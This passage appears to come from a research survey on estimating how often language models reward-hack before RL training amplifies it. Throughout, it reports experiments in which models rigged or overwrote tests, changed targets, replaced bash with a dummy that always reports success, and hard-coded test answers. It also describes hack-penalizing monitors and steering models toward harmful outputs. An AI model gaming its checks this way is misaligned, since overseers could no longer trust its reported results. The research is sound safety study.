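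The formula does not contain the number of candidates. As Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) explain in *Inference on Winners*, the scores already determine who won, so learning the winner's identity adds nothing to a Bayesian estimate that uses all the scores. This holds only if the prior is right. Analysts often use empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the scores themselves, as in the coin example. The paper simulates choosing American neighbourhoods by the adult incomes of children who grew up there. Empirical Bayes intervals with a bell-curve prior, which should have contained the true value 95% of the time, did so only 1% of the time in some urban areas and a little over 80% in others.

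*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) presents a method meant to make shrinkage less sensitive to the prior. Each experiment gets its own scale factor, drawn from an inverse-gamma distribution, which gives the prior heavier tails than a normal distribution. A result far from all the others therefore shrinks proportionally less. This suits companies that test many small website changes and occasionally find one with a large effect.

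### Inference without a prior

Andrews and colleagues correct the winner's score using only the scores and the size of the noise. If the runner-up scored 2.5, the winner must have scored more than 2.5, so its score follows a bell curve truncated at a known cutoff. Their conditional estimate is the true mean at which the winner's actual score would be the median of that truncated curve. It is equally likely to be too high or too low. For a winner that scored 3, with a noise standard deviation of 1, the method gives these estimates:

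| Runner-up's score | Conditional estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.97 |
| 2.5 | 1.93 |
| 2.9 | −3.84 |

The correction barely changes a clear winner's score, but it can give a narrow winner an absurdly low estimate. A candidate whose true mean is far below the cutoff will usually score just above it if it clears it at all, so such a score gives little idea of how far below the true mean lies. Danijel Kivaranovic and Hannes Leeb proved that the resulting confidence intervals have infinite expected length. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) restates the approach as a simple rule. At a 10% error level, the winner counts as a real effect if its p-value is less than a tenth of the runner-up's, so the test is hard to pass when the runner-up is close.

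The hybrid method avoids the absurd cases by first building a wide interval that allows for errors in every candidate's score at once, then doing the conditional calculation on the assumption that the truth lies inside it. The final interval can't be wider than the first. But the guarantee holds only on average over all the candidates that might have won, not for the particular one that did. In the neighbourhood data, the chosen areas had an average estimated advantage of 12.25 income percentiles before correction, 10.27 with the hybrid method and 8.19 with the conditional one. The average interval widths were 1.13, 3.58 and 21.46, respectively.

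These corrections can change a conclusion. In an earlier version of *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) reanalysed an experiment on matching charitable donations. Their corrected estimates for the best-performing offer fell below the conventional interval.

Sometimes the corrections change almost nothing, which can be just as informative. JOBSTART was a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. The programme raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years in San Jose but had little effect at the other 12 sites. The Department of Labor then tried the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135. The winner's curse is unlikely to explain this drop. San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections moved its estimate by at most $3, and the new results fell well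 outside the range expected from chance. Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the trial's standard errors, but these would have to be at least 1.72 times as large to reverse the finding. Something in San Jose, perhaps the programme's close ties to local employers, did not carry over to the new sites.

The zoom correction, from *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024), needs less information about the noise. It requires only a bound on how often errors of each size occur, and the errors may depend on one another in any way. A standard simultaneous interval allows for an error in every candidate's score, so for 100 candidates with independent normal noise, its margin is about 3.5 standard deviations instead of the usual 1.96. For each possible set of true values, the zoom correction gives a candidate far below the best a margin of half the distance between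 them. Errors that large are rare, which leaves most of the allowed error rate for the plausible contenders, so their margin can be narrower. As the winner's lead grows, the interval approaches the usual interval for a single candidate.

The winner's score is too high, so a symmetric interval around it has to be wide enough to reach the true value below it, and then extends equally far above for no benefit. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, simulated 100 candidates and found that even the narrowest symmetric interval with the right coverage was wider on average than the interval from another method. That method picks the winner from a copy of the scores with added noise, which leaves some information in the original scores for estimating the winner's true value.

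Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, also randomize the choice. When they select one winner, each candidate wins with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a temperature, the same form as the ideal KL-penalized policy. Because they know the chance of selection at every possible score, they can correct for it exactly. In one simulation, conditional intervals were 496% longer without randomization. The guarantee holds for the particular winner, such as drug A given that A came first, whereas an average guarantee covers only winning drugs in general. The method needs every candidate's score and the covariance of their errors.

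### Matching the correction to the decision

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, argue that the right correction depends on what the decision maker wants to know. Suppose two web pages are truly worth 10 and 9, and the second wins with an estimate of 11. That estimate is 2 above the winner's true value and 1 above the best page's true value. The difference of 1 is the regret, the value lost by picking the wrong page. The two errors always differ by the regret, so a method that estimates one of these quantities well can estimate another badly.

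In their simulations, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates when the two options were equally good. This method picks a winner with half the data, measures it with the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. When one option was clearly better, the uncorrected estimate was best. No method had lower regret than choosing the top scorer from all the data. In simulations based on JOBSTART, choosing with only half the data reduced the average effect at the chosen site by 26%.

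If the measured outcome is a proxy reward, choosing a hack may involve no regret in this sense, because the hack really does have the highest proxy reward.

### Luck and exploits

One can write the score of a response as

score = true value + exploit + noise.

Rerunning the same test on the same response changes the noise but not the exploit. Averaging many runs would therefore remove the noise and leave the other two terms. Winner's-curse corrections estimate that average without the extra runs, so they also leave the exploit in place.

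A response in *SimHack* that compiles and passes its own rigged test earns 3.5 points. If it does so on every run, the noise variance is zero and α is 1, so neither shrinkage nor the other methods change the score.

A noisy grader makes the error harder to see. Suppose that true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, that the noise has a variance of 1, and that 1% of candidates are hacks whose proxy reward is 5 points too high. Suppose also that a hack wins with a score of 7. On average, 5 of those points come from the exploit, 1 from real quality and 1 from luck. The hack's score would therefore average 6 over many runs, while its true value is 1. A normal prior fitted to all the candidates has an α of about 0.56 and shrinks the 7 to 3.9, which is too low as an estimate of the proxy reward and much too high as an estimate of the true value. The hack also stays in first place, because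 shrinkage preserves the ranking when all candidates have the same noise variance. A prior with heavier tails would shrink the hack's score less, leaving the estimate even further from its true value.

The conditional, hybrid and zoom methods make their smallest corrections when one candidate scores far above the rest, as a policy that has found a strong exploit does. If a winner's score survives correction, as San Jose's did, an analyst can rule out luck as the main explanation but still can't tell whether the score reflects excellent work or a strong exploit.

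Telling exploits apart from noise requires a second measure of the true objective, such as hidden tests or a human review of the code. Its errors must not coincide with the proxy's. Rerunning the same test doesn't help, and a second reward model is an intermediate case. For example, one reward model might always overrate a certain phrase that a model trained on other data does not overrate. Anyone optimizing against the first model can exploit this error, but it looks like noise to someone comparing many models.

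Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from one starting model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the others as proxies. They also calculated how much a proxy of a given accuracy should worsen the results of optimization if its errors were normally distributed. Accuracy partly predicted the results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different true rewards, so the noise model leaves out something important. The ten models also shared a starting point and most of their data, so the comparison would have missed an exploit that fooled all ten.

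The rise and fall in true value that Gao and colleagues measured also suggests that more than noise is involved, because average true value would keep rising with n if normally distributed noise were the only factor.

### Does the size of the gap reveal p?

Suppose an auditor has a good second measure and finds that the winners' proxy rewards far exceed their true values. The auditor might hope to work back from this gap to the base rate. The mixture above, with hacks inflated by 5 points, shows why this fails:

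| Base rate p | Candidates n | Hacks per batch, on average | Winners that are hacks | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 99.9% | about 6 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 99% | about 6 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 96% | about 6 |

In each case, about 5 points of the gap come from the exploit and about 1 from luck, so a perfect noise correction would still leave a gap of about 5. The base rates differ by a factor of 100, but a batch contains ten hacks on average in every row, so the best hack looks much the same in each.

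The gap depends mostly on how much the exploit raises the score. If hacks gained 10 points instead of 5, the gap would be about 11 at the same base rates. An average gap of 2.5 after noise correction could mean that half the winners are hacks inflated by 5, or that all of them are inflated by 2.5. An auditor who checks winners one by one can tell these cases apart by counting the large gaps, but that count gives only h, not p.

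### Two-group models

Statisticians often treat a set of scores as a mixture of two groups. Berman and colleagues did so when they modelled a commercial testing platform, where many changes have no effect and others have small ones. For hacks, the distribution of scores would be

f(x) = (1 − p) · f₀(x) + p · f₁(x),

where f₀ describes honest candidates and f₁ describes hacks. By Bayes' rule, a candidate with score x is a hack with probability p · f₁(x)/f(x).

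In the running example, the odds that a winner with a score of 7 is a hack are about 780 to 1 if p is 1%, and about 8,500 to 1 if p is 10%. The winner is almost certainly a hack in either case, but someone who doesn't already know p learns almost nothing about p from it.

The scores of all the candidates are far more useful. Half of the hacks score above 5, compared with about 1 in 5,000 honest candidates. So 0.52% of all candidates score above 5 if p is 1%, and 5.02% do if p is 10%. Doubling that share gives almost exactly p. Shrinkage also needs the scores of all the candidates, because m and s² describe the whole population. An analyst who fitted the prior to winners alone would find an average score of about 7.1 in all three rows of the table.

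Even with a complete set of scores, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the high-scoring group consists of hacks. If 1% of candidates were honest solutions truly worth 5 points more than the rest, the scores would have the same distribution as before, but p would be zero. To distinguish the two cases, somebody has to label at least some candidates with the second measure.

As with best-of-n, anyone who has all the candidates can label a random subset and count the hacks. A sample of 100 contains one hack on average if p is 1%, and ten if p is 10%. An auditor who chose between these two rates by checking whether the sample had at least five hacks would be right at least 97% of the time, without needing a prior, a noise model or the value of n. If p is 0.1%, about 90% of such samples contain no hacks. The scores are then useful again, because the auditor can label more of the high scorers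 and correct for the oversampling with the inverse weights described earlier.

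## Training experiments with a known starting rate

Several research groups have counted hacks in a model's responses before training it on a flawed reward. They also recorded how often the trained model hacked and, in some cases, when hacks became dominant. These experiments let researchers check whether they could have inferred the starting rate from the later measurements alone.

### From the final hack rate back to p

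Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with the same run_tests() loophole that *SimHack* uses. Before training, 0.09% of its responses hacked or tried to. In every run without countermeasures, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked in about 79% of their responses, and in another 14% they solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Best-of-n sampling would need an n of about 1,700 to turn 0.09% into 79%, and that number can't be derived from the training settings.

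The final rate could also vary widely while the starting rate stayed the same. In some runs, the three researchers added a monitor that penalized suspected hacks. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, three runs had an average final hack rate of 15%, but only one of those runs had learned to exploit the loophole. Across all runs with monitors, the final hack rate was usually either close to zero or between 40% and 60%.

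*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, making the test always pass, or changing the target to a number it can reach. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack.

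Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which were included because they passed the test. The fine-tuned models still hacked at a rate near zero when reinforcement learning began. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, ended with hack rates above 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also stayed near zero.

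Rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million both look near zero on a graph, so the Llama model may have started with a much lower p than the Qwen models. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that equal starting rates led to different outcomes. A second experiment varied the starting point by making hacks 5%, 10% or 20% of a fixed set of 2,000 fine-tuning examples. For Llama 3.2 3B, all three versions ended at a hack rate of about 80%. Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the 5% share and roughly 50% with the other two. The final hack rate therefore distinguished the 5% share from the 10% share for Qwen but not for Llama.

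Some hacks can also disappear from a final model's behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been exposed to o4-mini's hacks, overwrote the test in practically every hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target in every hack. An observer of either final model would conclude that the other kind of hack hardly existed, whatever its share at the start.

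When hacks are too rare to turn up in training, researchers have sometimes taught the model about them. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, either by describing the hacks in the prompt or by first training the model on synthetic documents about them. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated this work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They generated about 70,000 documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, describing three ways to cheat on coding tests.

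When the prompt didn't describe the hacks, the original models never hacked, and those trained on the documents hacked very rarely. After reinforcement learning, both Olmo models hacked reliably in both runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Golechha and colleagues also ran a version with both documents and prompt descriptions because of a configuration mistake, and all four models learned to hack in it.

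| Model and setting | Hack rate before reinforcement learning | Hack rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, run_tests() loophole (Wong, Engels and Nanda) | 0.09%, including attempts | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 1.2% hacks in fine-tuning data (Khalifa and colleagues) | near zero | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same data (Khalifa and colleagues) | near zero | near zero |
| Olmo 7B and 32B, documents only (Golechha and colleagues) | very low | high |
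| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, documents only (Golechha and colleagues) | very low | did not learn to hack |

The result in the last row does not hold for GPT-OSS in general. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B on a wider range of hackable coding tasks, without documents or hints, and it found hacks fairly easily. On some tasks it replaced the bash program, which runs commands, with a dummy that always reported success. Kimi K2.5 also learned to hack, though less readily. It had a lower starting propensity, but Yudelson and Ivanov also had more trouble finding good training settings for it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of p. They add that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover hacks without documents or prompts.

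*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack these problems very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Yet the smaller Qwen3-4B learned to use the run_tests() loophole in every ordinary run. A low final hacking rate on one set of loopholes is therefore poor evidence about p on another.

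p depends on the prompt, even when the loopholes are the same. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used about 25% and Qwen used fewer than 5%.

### Onset at six starting rates

The time a hack takes to take over might be a better guide to its starting rate than its final rate, because the times still differ between hacks when the final rates are all near 100%. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for training AI models, reports a direct test. Llama 3.2 1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a bonus whenever a story contained a particular word. The prompt never mentioned the word or the bonus. Each word had its own run of 100 steps, with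 128 stories per step.

A simple model gives the relationship one would expect. Suppose every training step multiplies the odds of the word by the same factor, e^g. After t steps the odds are

p/(1 − p) · exp(gt).

They reach 1, which means that half of the stories contain the word, at the onset step t₅₀ = −logit(p)/g. Rearranging gives

logit p = −g · t₅₀.

If the recipe fixed g, anyone who knew the recipe and the onset could calculate p. The last column of the table gives the g calculated from each word's actual numbers.

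| Word | Starting rate | Steps until half the stories contain it | Implied g per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – |

The onsets are in the expected order, but g varies almost fourfold. An analyst who took g from "midnight" and applied it to the onset for "copper" would infer a starting rate of 0.003%, about 100 times too low. For "Tuesday" the same calculation gives about 1 in 10 billion.

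Some of the starting rates are uncertain. The three lowest percentages fit counts of 1, 2 and 3 in 640 stories. A count of 1 in 640 has a 95% interval from 0.004% to 0.87%, and 3 in 640 from 0.10% to 1.4%, so "Tuesday" may not have been rarer than "ocean". But even the bottom of the interval for "Tuesday", about 1 in 25,000, is far above 1 in 10 billion.

The words also differed in how much the story had to change to include them. "Copper" fits into a forest story as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding it hardly affected other words. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, as the model moved from fairy-tale forests towards more specific adventure stories. This may be why the frequency of "Tuesday" grew so slowly.

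Prime Intellect concludes that no starting rate is too low for a hack to spread, though rarer hacks take longer. The data support this only down to about 1 in 640, where a rewarded story appears roughly every five steps. In Lyu and colleagues' run, which had a natural rate of 1 in 9,200, the few hacks never spread, making it a counterexample over the length of an actual training run.

### The same hack under different scoring

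In a second set of runs, Llama 3.2 1B wrote short texts under up to nine formatting rules, such as using no commas, with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". Prime Intellect kept the prompt the same and changed only how the rules counted towards the visible score. Since the base policy receives only the prompt, the starting rate p must have been the same in every run.

| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Onset |
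|---|---|---|
| Must pass every rule | stuck near 0 | step 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | step 47 |
| Must pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | step 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | step 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | step 77 |

With the growth rate from "copper", the estimate of p would be 0.8% from the first row and 0.005% from the last, about 150 times lower, even though both rows are for the same word and the same model.

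Hacking spread fastest when the visible score was out of reach or already perfect. In both cases all the texts in a batch earn about the same visible score, so the hidden bonus accounts for nearly all the differences in their total reward. If the training algorithm divides scores by their spread, as GRPO does, even a small bonus has a large effect. The same bonus has less effect when the visible score varies from text to text.

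A tighter specification can therefore speed up a hack. In another run, Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The rule made the visible score harder to raise, but the model still started using "silver". When a system prompt told the model not to write about metals, the hack began at step 41 instead of step 64. That prompt may have changed p, and because each condition has only one reported onset, some of the smaller differences between runs could be due to chance.

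### What *SimHack* adds

Deng and colleagues collected much more data on real coding problems. They did 325 training runs, using 33 recipes and two Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They measured the starting rate for the run_tests() loophole by sampling 1,024 responses to each of the 992 problems, about a million in all. A higher starting rate did not always lead to an earlier onset of hacking.

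Deng and colleagues designed four problem orders to delay hacking, selecting them with a simulator. Hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary orders of the same problems. Under the constant-growth formula, doubling the onset time squares the inferred odds, so a true starting rate of 1 in 1,000 would look like 1 in a million.

Onset also varied between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average. Even with g known exactly, an onset error of that size could make the estimate for a p of 0.1% as low as 0.02% or as high as 0.5%.

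The simulator models the recipe in far more detail than a single growth rate could. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other outcome. At each step, it uses these probabilities to draw random outcomes for the problems the recipe schedules. It then weights each outcome by its reward relative to the others on the same problem, as GRPO does, and adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch. Deng and colleagues fitted the size of these adjustments to real training runs.

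They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe and predicted the onset for the larger model under eight recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the simulator's ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. Predictions from five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. One recipe, with a low learning rate, had an error of zero in both averages, probably because none of its runs reached the 50% mark, in which case the scoring rule sets every onset to the last step. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, so the simulator is still more accurate.

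This is the best evidence that onset is predictable, but the prediction requires p as an input. The simulator needs the starting probabilities for every problem, the order of the problems, the number of rollouts, the learning-rate schedule and some reference runs. To use it in reverse, an analyst would search for starting probabilities that reproduce an observed onset, but many combinations of the 992 separate hack rates would fit that one number.

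The task is easier if the analyst already knows how the hack rates compare between problems and how often the model solves each one honestly, because only the overall level of hacking is then unknown. If growth is roughly steady, an onset error of 11.3% would place a true p of 0.1% between about 0.05% and 0.2%. An estimate that accurate would be useful, though direct sampling would usually be possible here too.

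### Why the two studies disagree

Prime Intellect found that a higher starting rate generally meant an earlier onset, while Deng and colleagues found exceptions. One reason for the difference is that the starting rates of the six words span a factor of about 500, so the trend is visible even when other influences change the onset by a factor of two. The onset differed by a single step between "copper" and "ocean", whose measured rates differ by a factor of 1.5.

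In the word experiment, everything except the word also stayed the same, and including the word had little downside for the model. By contrast, a coding model that starts with more hacks may also solve more problems, and honest solutions earn the same reward as rigged tests. Even with the same average hack rate, two coding policies can spread their hacks very differently across problems, which matters because the recipe determines when each problem comes up.

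### Equal hack rates, different futures

The hack rate may also leave out something about the policy itself. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on contest problems with exploitable tests. At regular checkpoints, they showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other AI models scored the answers.

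The model's ability to explain exploits rose at about step 103. Sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. Among checkpoints with a current hack rate below 5%, those with low combined scores on the three questions had a rate of 5% twenty steps later, compared with 37% for those with high scores. An observer who knew only the current hack rate would not have predicted this difference.

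They also changed the reward partway through. At step 180, when the model was hacking 40% of the time, they replaced the flawed tests with complete ones. The hack rate fell to 3%, but the model's answers about exploits hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Applying the original growth rate to this second run would imply a starting rate much higher than 3%.

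A hack's growth also depends on what tends to appear with it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with an AI judge that gave a bonus for one planted feature, such as self-praise or certain words. Hacking began to rise sharply in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478.

For each feature, they compared its odds in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was less common in successful responses, with odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 on the two sets of tasks, and it had the latest onsets, at steps 478 and 460. Blessing phrases in answers to health questions had an odds ratio of 1.02 and the earliest onset. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset was −0.83.

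The constant-growth model suggests why. If training multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward, g is proportional to the difference in average total reward between responses with the feature and responses without it:

g ∝ bonus + (average task score with the feature − average task score without it).

A feature that tends to appear in poor work loses part of its bonus this way. This explanation is plausible, but there were only six runs, and the odds ratio does not measure how common a feature is. Some of the late features may have been rare, which is how Wang and colleagues explain the two runs where hacking never took off.

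Some features also spread slowly after discovery. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the required words every time but the required format in only 66% of attempts. In training, the format's share of high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. A late onset can therefore mean that the hack was rare, that it earned little reward, or that the model could not produce it reliably.

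### The discovery argument

Because training can only reinforce responses that it samples, the timing of the first hack in a run gives an estimate of p that doesn't require a growth rate. If the first hack occurs at rollout N, p is probably near 1/N.

Suppose first that all rollouts are independent draws from the base policy. The chance of at least one hack in N rollouts is then again about 1 − exp(−Np), which is less than 5% if p is below 0.05/N. If p is above 3/N, the chance of reaching rollout N without a hack is less than 5%. A first hack at rollout 10,000 therefore puts p between about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 3,300. Knowing only that a hack appeared somewhere in the first N rollouts gives just the lower limit, because a hack would also be likely to appear if p were higher.

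The point at which hacking takes over is a poor substitute for the first hack when estimating the starting rate, p. In the experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda, p was 0.09% and each step had 256 rollouts, so the first hack or attempt would be expected after about four steps. Hacks took over after 80 to 100 steps, or roughly 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts. Treating that as the first hack would give a p of about 1 in 23,000, some 20 times too low. Part of the discrepancy could come from attempts that earned no extra reward, but most of the delay was probably the time hacking took to become common after the model first found it.

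Even with a complete log, the argument fails if the policy drifts before it first finds a hack. Training on honest solutions can make hacks more likely before any hack has been rewarded. Wong, Engels and Nanda observed something close to this. In one set of runs, a perfect monitor removed every successful hack from the updates, so no hack was reinforced, but the hack rate still rose from practically zero to 0.9% by the end of training. The updates still included correct solutions that also replaced the tests, and replacing tests became more common.

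A small upward drift in p can produce a large error in the estimate of its starting value. Suppose p starts at 1 in 10 million and rises by 10% per step for reasons unrelated to any hack. With 256 rollouts per step, the expected cumulative number of hacks passes 1 at about step 87, after some 22,000 rollouts. An analyst who assumed a fixed policy would estimate p at about 1 in 22,000, roughly 450 times its starting value.

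A weaker version of the argument still holds when the policy drifts. If no response has become more than W times as probable as it was under the base policy, the expected number of hacks in N rollouts is at most NWp. The lower limit on p then falls from 0.05/N to 0.05/(NW). In the first step of training the policy has not changed, so W is 1, and a hack among the first 256 rollouts puts p above about 1 in 5,000. Later in the run, W can be very large for responses that resemble what training has rewarded.

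When hack rates differ between prompts, the timing of the first hack also depends on the order of the prompts. Suppose that a model hacks half the time on one of 992 problems and never on the others, so that average p is about 1 in 2,000. If each step covers 16 problems with 16 rollouts each, going through all of them once takes 62 steps. The first hack appears when the vulnerable problem comes up, which could be at step 1, within the first 256 rollouts, or at step 62, after more than 15,000. Some of Deng and colleagues' recipes deliberately put the problems with the highest hack rates first or last.

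Hacking also spreads from one problem to another. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to rank problems by how much rewarding a hack on one raises the hack rate on the others. In one answer to the top-ranked problem, the model wrote out the expected results for three inputs and returned 0 for everything else. After training has rewarded such an answer, the first hack on another problem is weak evidence of how often the base policy hacked that problem.

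Hacking can also spread to tasks outside the training set. Khalifa and colleagues trained their models only on the arithmetic game but also tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 4% to 41%. The models had learned to tamper with files in the game, but on HumanEval they hard-coded the answers to the visible tests. No search took place on HumanEval, so there is no N to put into the formula.

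As with best-of-n, N must include failed searches. EleutherAI tried many variants of reinforcement learning without getting high hack rates, and Golechha and colleagues had to adjust their settings to encourage exploration before the document-trained models learned to hack. If a laboratory tries ten recipes of equal length and only the last produces a hack, a reader who sees only the successful run would set the lower limit on p ten times too high.

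## Estimating hack rates too small to count

Counting hacks in responses drawn from the base policy stops working when p is so small that the sample contains none.

A sample with no hacks still gives an upper limit on p. By the same reasoning as for the first hack in a training run, if N responses contain no hacks, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, or below 3 in a million for a million responses. That limit may be too high if the laboratory wants to be confident that a sample with as many responses as a training run has rollouts would contain fewer than 0.05 hacks on average. This would require a clean sample 60 times as large as the run. Estimating p with a standard error of 20% takes about 25 hacks, which means some 25 million responses if p is one in a million.

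Labelling errors also limit how small a hack rate can be measured. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five chat models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them, according to an AI judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a figure of 63% even if every answer were harmless. Anyone measuring a hack rate below the judge's false-alarm rate has to check the flagged responses in some other way.

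### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different policy q, called the proposal, under which hacks are common. It then corrects for the difference:

estimated p = (1/k) · Σ H(yᵢ) · π₀(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_k are the draws from q, π₀ is the base policy, and H is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. The correction is the same inverse weighting that can recover p from an optimized policy, except that the analyst now chooses q for the purpose. Suppose the base policy produces a certain hack once in a million responses and the proposal produces it once in ten. Among 1,000 draws there will be about 100 hacks, each with a weight of 0.00001, and the estimate comes out at one in a million.

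The best proposal is the base policy restricted to its hacks. Every weight would then equal p, so one draw would give p exactly. Nobody can compute those weights without knowing p, so in practice analysts look for a proposal that approximates this one.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the proposal favours the wrong hacks. Suppose the base policy has two ways to hack, A with probability 1 in a million and B with probability 9 in a million, so p is 1 in 100,000. The proposal produces A half the time and B once in 100,000 draws. In 99% of experiments with 1,000 draws, B never appears and the estimate is about ten times too low. In the other 1%, B appears with a weight of 0.9 and the estimate is about 90 times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average, but the usual underestimate cannot be detected from the weights, because the 500 or so draws of A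 all have the same small weight.

Angell and colleagues built their proposal with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, in this case to make harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer draws, for instance 500 draws for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

To keep the proposal close to the original model, they either let the steered model write only the first few tokens and the original model the rest, or blended the two models' probabilities for each next token. If the original model has a share α in the blend, any response it can give remains possible, so the overlap condition holds. But this guarantee is weak for long responses, because the weight of a T-token response can reach 1/α^T, which for α = 0.5 is about 1,000 at 10 tokens and 10³⁰ at 100. Choosing one of the two models at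 random to write each whole response would cap every weight at 1/α, so with α = 0.5 the estimate would never need more than twice as many draws as plain sampling.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, reached much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them more often, with a penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. They tested this on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with the training of the copy included. In their tests, the approach in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which makes small changes to whole responses and keeps the promising ones, never hit the events with probabilities below about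 10⁻⁵.

The estimates are still rough. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, a small early language model, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16, for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. The method also needs a smooth stand-in for the event, to measure during training whether the copy is getting closer. For test-tampering, a laboratory would have to design that stand-in, and the copy would probably learn the kinds of tampering the designers had in mind. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids a separate proposal by sampling from the base model itself and shifting more of the sampling to promising partial responses as they are written.

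### Reasoning interpolation

EleutherAI has tried importance sampling on reward hacking itself, using its coding problems with planted exploits. Each prompt included a hint with enough information to carry out the exploit. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote out its reasoning before answering. EleutherAI fine-tuned it on one set of exploits, saved checkpoints during training, and measured how often each checkpoint used exploits of other types.

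To make a proposal distribution for importance sampling, EleutherAI fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, on questions paired with exploitative solutions of the types to be tested, with no reasoning in between. When the donor then wrote reasoning before its answers, it still hacked in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually revealed the intention to hack. EleutherAI put the first few words of that reasoning at the start of the studied model's reasoning and let the studied model finish, a method they call reasoning interpolation. Because the studied model writes everything after this prefix, the importance weight is the prefix's probability under the studied model divided by its probability under the donor.

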